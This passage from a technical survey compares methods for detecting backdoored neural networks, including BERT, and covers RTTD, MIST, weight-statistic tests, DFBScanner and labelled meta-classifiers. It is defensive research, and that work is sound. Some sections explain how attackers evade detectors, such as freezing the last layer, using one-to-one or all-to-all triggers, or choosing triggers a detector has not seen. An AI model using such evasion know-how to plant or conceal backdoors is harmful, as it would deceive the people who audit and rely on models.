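The decision is the same as if she had trained all 99 clean networks, so the false-alarm rate is still 1%. She needs to train all 99 only if the suspect keeps outscoring them. Stopping early shows only that the suspect's score was not extreme enough for an alarm, and the suspect may still have a backdoor.

The same procedure is too expensive for a large model that its developer trained only once. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs 8.4 × 10²² operations, or about 58,000 hours on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At $2 an hour, one run costs about $117,000 and 99 runs cost $11.6 million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 99 reference runs would cost almost $10 billion,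 and even the 18 runs for the fit would cost $1.8 billion.

A defender could reduce the computation by checking only the last stage of training. If the supplier fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on 2 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used in the original training, one reference run would take about 58 hours and 99 would take about 5,800, a tenth of the time for the original training. But she would have to trust the checkpoint from which the fine-tuning started.

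### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of alarms are correct. That depends on how many of the networks she tests have backdoors. If π is this share, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose ten of 1,000 suspect networks have backdoors and the detector catches nine of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about ten of the 990 clean networks, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. The table gives the share of alarms that are correct for a detection rate of 90% and the lowest false-alarm rate that each number of held-out networks allows.

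| Suspects with a backdoor | 12 held-out networks (7.7% false alarms) | 99 held-out networks (1%) | 999 held-out networks (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 47% |

Nobody knows what share of published networks are backdoored, but the IARPA programme's final report found that hidden triggers were not appearing outside laboratories at the time, so even the bottom row may assume too high a share. The top row better fits an auditor who already has a reason to distrust a supplier.

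If many suspects share an architecture and a training recipe, an auditor can test them all against the same clean networks. She may then care more about the share of her alarms that are false than about the false-alarm rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected value of this share to a chosen level q. The auditor sorts the m suspects' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k suspects. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds on average for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same held-out clean networks.

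That dependence makes some methods unreliable. An auditor could use Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, to check whether a batch contains any backdoor. But Bates and colleagues calculate that when there are three times as many suspects as held-out networks, and both numbers are large, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so about 20.5% of the time.

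The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also needs small p-values. With 99 held-out clean networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. If there are 1,000 suspects and the false discovery rate is limited to 10%, at least 100 suspects must reach that value before the procedure flags any. If ten suspects are backdoored and all reach it, only about ten clean ones will also do so by chance, so the procedure will flag none. To flag a group of ten, the auditor needs p-values of 0.001, which require at least 999 held-out clean networks.

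## Is it better to compare behaviour than weights across repeated runs?

If two clean networks behave the same way but have different weights, a detector that compares weights counts the difference as run-to-run variation, and a backdoor has to stand out against that variation. Training more clean networks doesn't fix this, because the problem is the choice of measurement. Two later detectors, RTTD and MIST, also use repeated clean training to establish what is normal, but they compare how networks respond to images.

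A network's behaviour on clean images may reveal a backdoor, even though a backdoored network is about as accurate on them as a clean one. Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is correct. Two networks that both label a photograph as a cat can still give different scores to the other classes, react differently when part of the photograph is hidden, and produce different numbers in their hidden layers. Learning a backdoor may change any of these without changing the label.

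### Repeating a short stretch of training

Jia and colleagues designed RTTD ("Replicate Training To Detect") for a client who rents computing power from several cloud providers. One main server does the whole training run and returns the weights at regular intervals. For some of these intervals, the client also sends the same starting weights, data and recipe to the other servers. Each server trains for the same few thousand steps, so the weights from honest servers have little time to diverge.

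The client doesn't know which servers are honest, but she assumes a minimum number of honest ones, say 8 out of 16. She tests the main server in four steps:

1. She measures the distance between every pair of returned networks. There are 120 pairs: 28 of two honest servers, 64 of an honest and a dishonest one, and 28 of two dishonest ones.
2. She sorts the distances and finds the 28 consecutive ones with the smallest variance. These should be the honest pairs, because dishonest servers with different backdoors differ from the honest servers, and from one another, by varying amounts.
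3. She takes the 15 distances between the main server and the others. If the main server is honest, seven of them should resemble the 28 distances in the cluster.
4. She looks for such a group of seven with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

The test compares two sets of numbers through their cumulative shares. If F(x) is the share of the cluster's distances that are at most x, and G(x) is the same share for the main server's seven distances, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

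D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. RTTD flags the server if the p-value is below 0.01. The client can test every other server in the same way.

Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight dishonest servers, and RTTD classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly. It caught all 120 dishonest servers, although many of their backdoors worked only slightly more often than chance. The one error was a false alarm about an honest server early in training. That server's p-value was 0.002, and every dishonest server's was below 0.001, so a stricter cut-off would have avoided the error. But Jia and colleagues could only know that after seeing the results. The 240 results are also not independent, because servers in the same experiment share a cluster.

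They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic. Three servers were honest, and two planted backdoors that responded to particular words or to a particular sentence structure. RTTD classified all five correctly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't have produced this result at the 0.01 level, because with so few servers even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.2:

| Honest servers | Distances in the cluster | Main server's distances to compare | Smallest possible p-value |
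|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 0.0000003 |

If the sets have a and b members and don't overlap, the p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose a items from a + b. This fits Jia and colleagues' finding that RTTD needs about six honest servers for 95% accuracy, however many dishonest ones there are. For smaller groups they replaced the test with a rule based on the median absolute deviation, and presumably used that rule for BERT too. The rule made no errors with five or more servers, but they concede its cut-off is arbitrary.

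A defender who trains her own reference networks can skip much of this procedure because she already knows they are clean. She doesn't have to identify clean networks by their low variance or assume that dishonest servers use different backdoors. She could compute the suspect network's average distance to her references and rank it among the same averages for held-out clean networks, as in the conformal test.

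She would still need the weights from the start of the supplier's last stretch of training, and a clean result would apply only to that stretch. When Jia and colleagues started from a checkpoint that already contained a backdoor, RTTD correctly cleared the honest servers that continued training from it, but the networks those servers returned may still have contained the old backdoor.

The clean runs can be short because each repeats only one stretch of training. Jia and colleagues divided a training run into 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Repeating one stretch on 15 other servers takes 30,000 steps in total, a third of the full run, whereas 15 complete reference runs would take 15 times as many steps as the original. But if the attacker needed only one stretch to plant the backdoor, checking one stretch at random would catch it about 2% of the time. Jia and colleagues argue that later clean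 training tends to erase a backdoor that the attacker doesn't reinforce.

### Five ways to measure the distance

RTTD works with any measure of distance between networks, and Jia and colleagues compared five. Two use the weights. One treats all the weights of a network as a vector and takes the cosine distance between two networks' vectors, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The other does the same after aligning the neurons, which barely changed the distances.

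The other three measure behaviour. Output distance is the cosine distance between the networks' raw class scores on a set of clean images. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the activations of a hidden layer, the numbers that its neurons produce. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, give the usual definition. Let A be a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, the matrix K = AAᵀ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of images. For two networks,

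CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

For example, suppose each layer has one neuron. The first network's neuron gives 1, 0 and −1 for three images, and the second network's gives 1, −1 and 0. CKA is then the square of the correlation between these outputs, 0.5² = 0.25. Reordering the neurons or rotating all the activations together doesn't change K, so it doesn't change CKA. The rotation that may have made the weight mixture fail in the ArcFace experiment would therefore not affect CKA.

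Zest compares networks by how they respond to partly hidden images. It divides each reference image into segments, hides random combinations of them, and records the network's outputs. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which segments are visible, so the coefficients show how much each segment contributes to each class. Zest joins the coefficients for all the images into one vector, the network's signature, and measures the cosine distance between two networks' signatures.

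Suppose an image has two segments, and two networks give these probabilities for "cat":

| Visible segments | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left only | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Right only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The left segment adds 0.5 in network A and 0.3 in network B, and the right segment adds 0.3 in A and 0.5 in B. The networks give the same answer on the full image, but their signatures, (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), are a cosine distance of 0.12 apart.

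With the ordinary training recipe, all five measures separated the honest pairs from the others. The weight distances became unreliable when dishonest servers trained more slowly than the client had asked, because the networks' weights then stayed close to their starting point. Jia and colleagues generally prefer Zest and CKA because networks with very similar weights can still behave differently.

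This is weaker evidence against comparing weights than it may appear, because Jia and colleagues reduced each pair of networks to one cosine over all the weights, most of which came from the shared checkpoint. Huster and colleagues subtract the checkpoint first, and Unnervik and Marcel examine separate layers or weight vectors, but Jia and colleagues don't report doing either. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as a powerful approach in the IARPA programme, although the detectors they mean learned from labelled examples of backdoored networks.

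Comparing behaviour does not remove run-to-run variation either. When the client raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the Zest distances between honest networks varied so much that RTTD could no longer find their cluster reliably. RTTD was only 74.0% accurate when the repeated stretch began from random weights. That figure must come from runs outside the 15 experiments, which contained only one error. Summers and Dinneen found that, early in training, even a tiny change in one weight can make two networks behave very differently for a while.

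### Comparing networks that share no starting weights

Networks trained from different random initial weights may end up behaving similarly enough to compare. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority secretly orders a network from a training service and compares it with its own networks, trained from different random seeds.

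The attacker taught the network to put a whole category of unrelated images into one of its classes, for example to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, without adding a trigger pattern. The authority trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks. It scored a suspect by its median distance from the clean ones and chose the threshold that best separated the two groups. The score uses only clean networks, but the threshold depends on backdoored ones, so this is not one-class detection.

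Berta and colleagues tried 100 combinations of images, distance formulas and ways of combining the distances. The cosine distance between raw class scores was the most reliable formula, and the standard deviation across images was a robust way to combine its values. With ordinary clean test images, these settings gave the following results, leaving out one network at a time and classifying it with the rest:

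| Task | Network type | Correct out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 28 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-18 | 26 |
| Ten dog breeds | ResNet-18 | 20 |
| 100 people's faces | ResNet-18 | 21 |

These networks had different starting weights, so comparing their weights directly would have made little sense. Berta and colleagues did not test any weight distance. Their results show that comparing behaviour can work without a shared checkpoint, but that its success depends heavily on the task.

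The face recognition result is the most relevant to Unnervik and Marcel's problem. The attacker trained the network to identify one outsider as one of the 100 people it was meant to recognize. This is similar to Mrs. Balk wanting to pass as Mr. Atkinson, except that this attack used no checkerboard. The method classified 21 of 28 networks correctly with test images and 24 with training images. Choosing the training images after seeing both results would overstate the method's accuracy, and they gave worse results than test images on most of the other tasks.

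Berta and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. At a moderate strength, this raised the result to 28 out of 28 on both CIFAR-10 and the ten ImageNet classes. An authority can request adversarial training when it orders a test network, but this isn't an option for an auditor examining an existing network. Training the reference networks takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one network. The method can also flag a supplier who saved money by training for fewer passes than agreed.

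Comparing behaviour can work even when the defender trusts none of the networks. Wang and colleagues compare networks from two providers and search for a trigger that makes their activations as different as possible, as measured by CKA. The networks can have different architectures, which would make most weight comparisons impossible. But like Unnervik's model pairing, this method doesn't measure how much clean runs normally differ.

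### Measuring the effect of an update

Pasini and colleagues' MIST ("Model Incremental Spectra Tracking") is another way to avoid comparing unrelated networks. It measures how much a network changes during fine-tuning and compares this with the changes that clean fine-tuning causes. The defender must already trust the network as it was before fine-tuning.

To collect clean changes, she randomly splits her trusted training data in half. She trains a network from scratch on one half, keeps a copy, and fine-tunes it on the other half. Pasini and colleagues repeated this 15 times, with a new split each time. The 15 pairs don't need the same starting weights, because MIST compares each network only with its own earlier version.

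MIST summarizes a layer by its activation spectrum, a histogram of the values its neurons produce before the non-linear function. For each class, the defender takes the clean test images that the network assigns to that class, collects the values from the last convolutional layer, scales them to lie between −1 and 1, and calculates the share in each interval of the histogram. The spectrum doesn't record which neuron produced which value, so reordering the neurons doesn't change it.

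For example, with four intervals, a class might have the spectrum (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) before an update and (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) after it. The change is the ordinary distance between the two:

√(0² + 0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

A network with ten classes gives ten such numbers per update, and MIST applies the chi-squared test described earlier to them.

A histogram also discards information. If a backdoor swaps the responses of two neurons, the spectrum stays the same even though the two neurons affect the next layer differently. MIST still depends on the choice of layer. Pasini and colleagues found in preliminary tests that adding other layers made detection worse.

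The experiment covered eight kinds of backdoor, with ten backdoored networks of each kind and ten clean ones for every dataset. It was then repeated after an additional clean update, without collecting new reference changes.

| Dataset (classes) | Accuracy, one update | Accuracy, two updates | Backdoors caught out of 80, one → two | Clean networks flagged out of 10, one → two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
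| CIFAR-10 (10) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 77 → 76 | 0 → 1 |
| House numbers (10) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 72 → 77 | 0 → 2 |
| Road signs (43) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 80 → 80 | 0 → 2 |
| Faces by attribute (8) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 57 → 64 | 0 → 1 |
| Average or total | 0.95 | 0.89 | 286 → 297 | 0 → 6 |

(The column headings in Pasini and colleagues' results for two updates appear to be in the wrong order. Taken literally, they would mean nine false alarms among ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, and an accuracy of about 50% instead of the 95% printed beside most of them. The counts above use the order that matches the accuracies.)

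The average accuracy obscures a large rise in false alarms. After the second update, MIST caught slightly more backdoors, 93% instead of 89%, but its false-alarm rate rose from zero to 15%. The threshold should have produced a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of six or more false alarms among 40 independent clean networks is about four in a trillion.

Pasini and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the gradual drift of repeatedly updated networks, and suggest collecting new reference changes when more clean data becomes available. The defender could also train references that go through two updates from the start. The Mahalanobis distance measures deviations from the average in both directions, so an unusually small change can also raise an alarm, and a second update could look suspicious because it changes the network less than the first.

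The road sign results also depend on an assumption about clean variation that the data can't test. Each update has 43 numbers, but 15 clean pairs can show variation in at most 14 independent directions. Shrinkage assigns each of the other 29 directions the same variance, which is a fraction w of the average variance.

The value of w determines how sensitive MIST is to changes in the unobserved directions. The threshold for 43 classes is about 77, so an update that deviates in only one of these directions has to shift by 6.2 average standard deviations to raise an alarm if w is 0.5, or by 2.8 if w is 0.1. MIST classified all 90 road sign networks correctly after one update, so the assigned variance suited that test, but a different kind of clean update could vary more in those directions.

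MIST's advantage may come partly from comparing changes instead of finished networks, and a defender could compare changes in weights too. How far a layer's weights move during fine-tuning doesn't depend on the order of its neurons, as long as the order is the same before and after. The defender could measure this distance for each layer in 15 clean pairs and apply the same test. Pasini and colleagues did not try this, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from measuring activations and how much from having a trusted earlier version.

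### Choosing between the measures

The methods need different things from the defender and the supplier:

| | Weight mixture | RTTD | MIST | Berta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting weights | yes, in the tests that worked | yes | only within each pair | no |
| What the defender needs from the supplier | weights of the suspect | weights before and after a stretch of training | network before and after an update | outputs of the suspect |
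| Images needed to score a suspect | none | a few clean ones | clean test images for every class | clean test images |
| Clean training | 18 fine-tuning runs, plus runs for the threshold | one short stretch on about six honest servers | 15 rounds of training and fine-tuning | 14 full runs, plus 14 backdoored ones |
| Clean changes that can cause false alarms | a different recipe, probably | a high learning rate, or an early stage of training | a second update | shorter training |

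Comparing behaviour is clearly better than comparing weights when the clean networks started from different random weights, or when a layer can rotate without changing the network's outputs. The case for comparing behaviour is much weaker when all the networks start from the same checkpoint and train briefly with the same recipe. Weight distances worked in Jia and colleagues' ordinary experiments, and Unnervik and Marcel's mixture model separated all their clean and backdoored networks under similar conditions.

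Weights may even be more sensitive than behaviour to a backdoor that affects very few inputs. The triggers in the RTTD and MIST experiments worked on images of any class, and most of the tasks had between 8 and 43 classes. By contrast, a one-to-one backdoor in a network that recognizes 10,575 people may hardly change its response to anyone except the impostor and the victim. Averaging over clean photographs of many people would then dilute the effect, as overall accuracy does, and a defender doesn't know whose photographs to examine more closely.

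No published study appears to have run the weight mixture and either RTTD or MIST on the same networks. Unnervik's second experiment would be a good first test, because the weight mixture did poorly there. Someone with access to those networks could compute the CKA between each test network's embeddings and those of the reference networks, without any new training. If CKA separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones, this would suggest that the weight mixture failed because of rotation. If CKA also failed, the backdoors may have had too little effect on the embeddings of clean photographs.

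## How does it compare with tests on a single network and with detectors trained on backdoored examples?

A defender may lack the data, the recipe or the computing power to train clean reference networks. Some detectors need none of these because they compare the suspect network's classes only with one another. Others need more preparation than Unnervik and Marcel's mixture because they learn from both clean and backdoored networks.

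### Using the other classes as the reference

The last layer of an ordinary classifier has one row of weights for each class. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features z, the last layer multiplies z by each row, and the network picks the class with the highest result. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) argued that a backdoor raises the average weight in the row of the attacker's target class.

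Their argument starts from the way training updates this layer. Each training image changes row i by

ΔWᵢ = η (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) z

Here η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the image's label is class i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network currently gives class i. The bracket is positive only for images labelled i, so a clean row grows along the features of its own class and shrinks along those of the others. Poisoned images come from every class but carry the target's label, so the target's row also grows along the features of all the other classes. In most classifiers the previous layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so these features can't be negative and adding them raises the row's average.

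Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, which looks for one outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second-largest average) / (largest average − smallest average)

Suppose a clean network with eight classes has the row averages −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Then Q is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. If a backdoor raises the last average from 0.03 to 0.09, Q becomes 0.07/0.12, or 0.58. For eight classes, the outlier cutoff in Dixon's table is 0.468 at 90% confidence, so the defender would flag this network without having seen any other.

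Fields and colleagues tested Q on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from the IARPA programme. When the triggers were small coloured polygons, Q caught 98% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones at a threshold of 0.38. The results for photo-filter triggers are inconsistent. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but its table gives a miss rate of 16.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Even at a false-alarm rate of 44.6%, the miss rate in the table is 4.7%, still higher than the 2% in the text.

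The same statistic did much worse in a wider test. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1,200 networks backdoored with many kinds of trigger and to 210 clean ones. It caught 64.1% of the backdoored networks and flagged 11.4% of the clean ones, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. Among networks trained on handwritten digits, it caught 15% of the backdoored ones and flagged 45.5% of the clean ones.

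Neural Cleanse, an older method, also uses the other classes as its reference, but it examines the network's behaviour. For each class, it searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose that class. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. This approach, called trigger inversion, is slow when there are many classes. According to Yu and colleagues, it takes more than eight days for a network with 250 classes. At that rate, checking all 10,575 people in Unnervik's dataset would take about 11 months.

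### When no single class stands out

The argument for Q depends on the trigger working on images of every class. A one-to-one backdoor doesn't meet this condition. If only Mrs. Balk's photographs carry the trigger and the label "Atkinson", Mr. Atkinson's row gains the features of one other person instead of more than ten thousand, and its average may rise too little to stand out.

In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger makes the network label each input as the next class, so it labels a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. Each row then gains the features of one other class. If all eight averages in the example rise by 0.06, Q is still 0.17.

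Even a backdoor with a single target can escape detection if the average of the target's row starts out low. Suppose the attacker raises the first average in the example from −0.03 to 0.03. The same increase of 0.06 exposed the last class, but now two classes share the highest average, so Q is zero. Fields and colleagues missed a backdoored age classifier because the target's average had risen from an unusually low starting point. Clean reference networks would give each class its own baseline, so a defender could notice the rise if that class's average normally varied by much less than 0.06 between runs.

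A network can also favour a class through its offset rather than its average weight. In one of Yu and colleagues' networks, the target class had the largest offset but an unremarkable average weight.

An attacker can avoid changing the last layer. Yu and colleagues trained a clean network, froze its last layer and trained the rest on poisoned data. Their detector, which also examines only the last layer, then caught 11.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 2.5% of the road sign ones. The attack reduced the trigger's success rate by eight to nine percentage points. Because this attack moves the backdoor into earlier layers, a comparison of those layers with clean reference networks could still find it.

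Many face recognition networks end at the embedding and have no layer with one row per class. The weight mixture has a clear advantage over Q on these networks because it doesn't need such a layer.

### Sixty-two measurements of the last layer

Yu and colleagues tried to make up for the weakness of any single statistic by combining many. Their detector, DFBScanner, starts from 13 indicators for each class:

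- the average weight, its absolute value, and the variance and standard deviation of the weights;
- two measures of the row's length, and its share of the layer's total "energy", which is based on squared weights;
- the offset, and two ways of adding it to the weights;
- how far the row points away from the other rows, and a measure of how certain the network is about the class;
- a combination of the average weight and the offset, each measured relative to the other classes.

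DFBScanner then adds measures of how far each indicator's value for one class is from its values for the other classes, which brings the total to 62. It averages a selection of these into one score per class. The scores form a profile, and the detector flags the suspect network if the cosine similarity between its profile and the average profile of clean networks falls below a threshold.

For example, suppose the average clean profile for three classes is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and the suspect's is (0.4, 0.4, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 would flag the suspect. A suspect with a profile of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) would not be flagged, because multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the similarity at 1. DFBScanner nevertheless caught all 120 all-to-all backdoors in one test, so these must have affected the classes unevenly.

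DFBScanner takes only about a millisecond per suspect network, but it isn't really a single-network test, because Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to select its indicators, thresholds and clean profiles.

The headline result is a detection rate of 97.17% with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, or 2 of 210 clean networks. On the full benchmark, which includes those networks and many more, the detection rate was almost the same, 97.22%, but the false-alarm rate was 4.19%, or 16 of 382. If the settings were the same in both tests, the 172 additional clean networks produced 14 false alarms, a rate of 8%. Detection varied with architecture, from 66% for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 100% for several others.

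A smaller experiment in the same work is closer to Unnervik and Marcel's method. Yu and colleagues imagined a defender who downloads a batch of networks without knowing which are clean. They mixed one, two or three backdoored networks into each group of clean ones with the same architecture and task, then looked for networks whose profiles differed from the rest. Over the three versions of the test, they caught 104 of 108 backdoored networks and never flagged more than one of the 382 clean ones. They don't state whether they had already used labelled networks to select the indicators, which could have improved the results.

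The clean networks in this benchmark were trained from scratch with different seeds, which is the case where comparing raw weights works worst. Most of the indicators, such as averages and lengths, don't depend on the order of a row's entries, and the rows keep their order because each belongs to a named class. DFBScanner therefore avoids the permutation problem without aligning any neurons. A defender with clean reference networks could fit a distribution to the same indicators instead of the raw weights, without needing any backdoored networks.

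### Learning from labelled networks

A detector that learns from labelled examples doesn't need a theory of how a backdoor changes weights. Huster and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the weights of clean and backdoored networks with the same architecture. After dividing each block of weights by its standard deviation and, for fine-tuned networks, subtracting the shared checkpoint, they proceeded in three steps:

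1. They trained a small classifier on each block separately and kept the 25 blocks that best distinguished held-out networks.
2. For every weight in these blocks, they calculated how well that weight alone ranked the training networks, and kept the 1,000 weights with an AUC furthest from 0.5.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a backdoor as p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c · θ + b))). Here θ holds the 1,000 weights of a network, and c and b are the numbers that the classifier learns.

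They first sorted the weights within each block for networks with different random starts, so the classifier could learn, for example, that backdoored networks have more extreme large weights.

| Networks | Starting weights | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
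| Road signs, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting seems to worsen the results for two of the pretrained architectures here, but on the IARPA programme's test server, the classifier scored 0.99 for the same round with or without sorting.

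Training on labelled examples can reveal differences that a simple outlier test misses. Huster and colleagues expected backdoored networks to have larger weights, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. In one round of the programme, the average size of the weight matrices distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones no better than chance. A classifier given the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time. The difference was in the pattern of sizes across layers, which the classifier needed labelled examples to learn.

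Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 labelled networks per architecture, although 20 were enough in one experiment on small images of clothing. The 18 backdoored networks from Unnervik's second experiment are few by this standard, but they would be enough for a first test of whether labels help where the mixture failed.

*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco et al., 2023) replaced the linear classifier with a meta-model, a neural network that takes another network's weights as its input. Langosco and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The meta-model was more than 99% accurate when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. For other triggers, they claim only "some success".

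### Triggers that the detector has not seen

An attacker can choose a trigger that the detector wasn't trained on. Huster and colleagues tested this case with two triggers on the clothing images, a checkerboard and a faint watermark. They trained the detector on networks backdoored with one trigger and tested it on networks backdoored with the other. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0, so the detector had apparently learned something common to both backdoors.

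The classifier failed in round 13 of the IARPA programme, which tested detectors for networks that locate objects in images. The training and test networks differed in both their data and their triggers, and the classifier's AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. The best competitor reached 0.93 with a form of trigger inversion, the only technique to exceed 0.8. In the other five rounds that Huster and colleagues entered with this classifier, its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.0.

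Clean-only training seems to avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on any particular backdoor. But it also gives the detector no way to learn which differences matter. Suppose a defender summarizes each network by 100 independent numbers, which all have a standard deviation of 1 among clean networks, and a backdoor shifts one of them by 3:

| Detector | AUC for the familiar backdoor | AUC if another backdoor shifts a different number |
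|---|---|---|
| Clean-only: adds up all 100 squared deviations | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Labelled: has learned to look at the one number | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The clean-only detector works equally well on both backdoors, but not very well on either, because the other 99 numbers add noise. The labelled detector is excellent, but only against backdoors like those it was trained on. Real detectors fall between these extremes, since different backdoors may have some effects in common.

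### What a detector loses without backdoored examples

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of training directly. Its detector, MNTD, examines a network's outputs instead of its weights. It gives each network ten inputs and joins the outputs into one list, which a small classifier turns into a score. The ten inputs start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the classifier so that the outputs best reveal a backdoor.

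Xu and colleagues trained the full version on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks. They chose the trigger's size, position, pattern, transparency and target class at random to cover many possible attacks. They used only clean networks to train the one-class version and adjust its ten inputs.

| Task and trigger | AUC, clean networks only | AUC, clean and backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, small patch | 0.616 | 0.998 |
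| Digits, blended pattern | 0.5 or less | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.640 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10, blended pattern | 0.738 | 0.955 |
| Spoken commands, short segment | 0.875 | 0.999 |
| Spoken commands, blended pattern | 0.859 | 0.998 |
| Electricity use, short segment | 0.944 | 0.981 |
| Electricity use, blended pattern | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Film reviews, added words | 0.5 or less | 0.892 |

The version trained on backdoored examples did as well as the one-class version or better on every task, and much better on most. It also did better on attacks that were not in its training examples. Xu and colleagues tested both versions on seven such combinations of attack and task, including all-to-all backdoors and backdoors added to a finished network by retraining it. The version trained on backdoored examples had an AUC of at least 0.928 on all seven. The one-class version's AUC ranged from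 0.5 or less to nearly 1.0 and was never higher than the other version's.

These results weaken the usual argument for training detectors only on clean networks, which is that such detectors handle unknown attacks better. A detector trained on a sufficiently varied set of backdoors made by the defender may also detect new ones. The Round 13 results suggest that this works only if the training networks also resemble the tested networks in other respects.

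However, the comparison probably exaggerates the loss for a defender like Unnervik and Marcel's. Xu and colleagues assumed a defender who trains her networks on only 2% of the training set, while the suspects are trained on 50%. On CIFAR-10, her clean networks were 39% accurate and the clean suspects 61%. A one-class detector could easily flag all the suspects as unusual, clean or not. Training on backdoored examples helps a detector ignore such differences, because its clean and backdoored training networks use the same small dataset. Unnervik and Marcel's reference networks are trained on as much data as the suspect, so they avoid this mismatch.

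The one-class version's ten inputs also had to be chosen without using backdoored networks to find out which inputs were revealing. Choosing layers and principal components for the weight mixture is difficult for a similar reason. A defender could train a few dozen backdoored networks to make these choices and still set the alarm threshold on held-out clean networks. The conformal test described earlier is valid for any score, including one that a classifier learned from labelled networks, as long as the held-out networks were not used in training.

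Preparing MNTD's 4,096 networks for digit recognition took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and checking each suspect network then took under three milliseconds. In a smaller test, 128 clean and 128 backdoored networks were enough for good results. These networks are small, and each trains in 12 seconds. Preparing even 256 versions of a large network would take far more computation, so a detector trained on labelled examples makes most sense for someone checking many suspects of the same kind.

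### Other datasets, larger networks and language models

Labelled networks don't always have to match the suspect exactly. When Xu and colleagues trained MNTD's networks on a different collection of digits, the AUC for digit recognition stayed at about 0.99. With a substitute for CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended patterns. On a cat-versus-dog task, it was between 0.81 and 0.90 for architectures that weren't used to train the detector. MNTD can compare different architectures because it uses each network's outputs on the same ten inputs. A classifier that takes individual weights as input can't normally be applied to an architecture with different layers.

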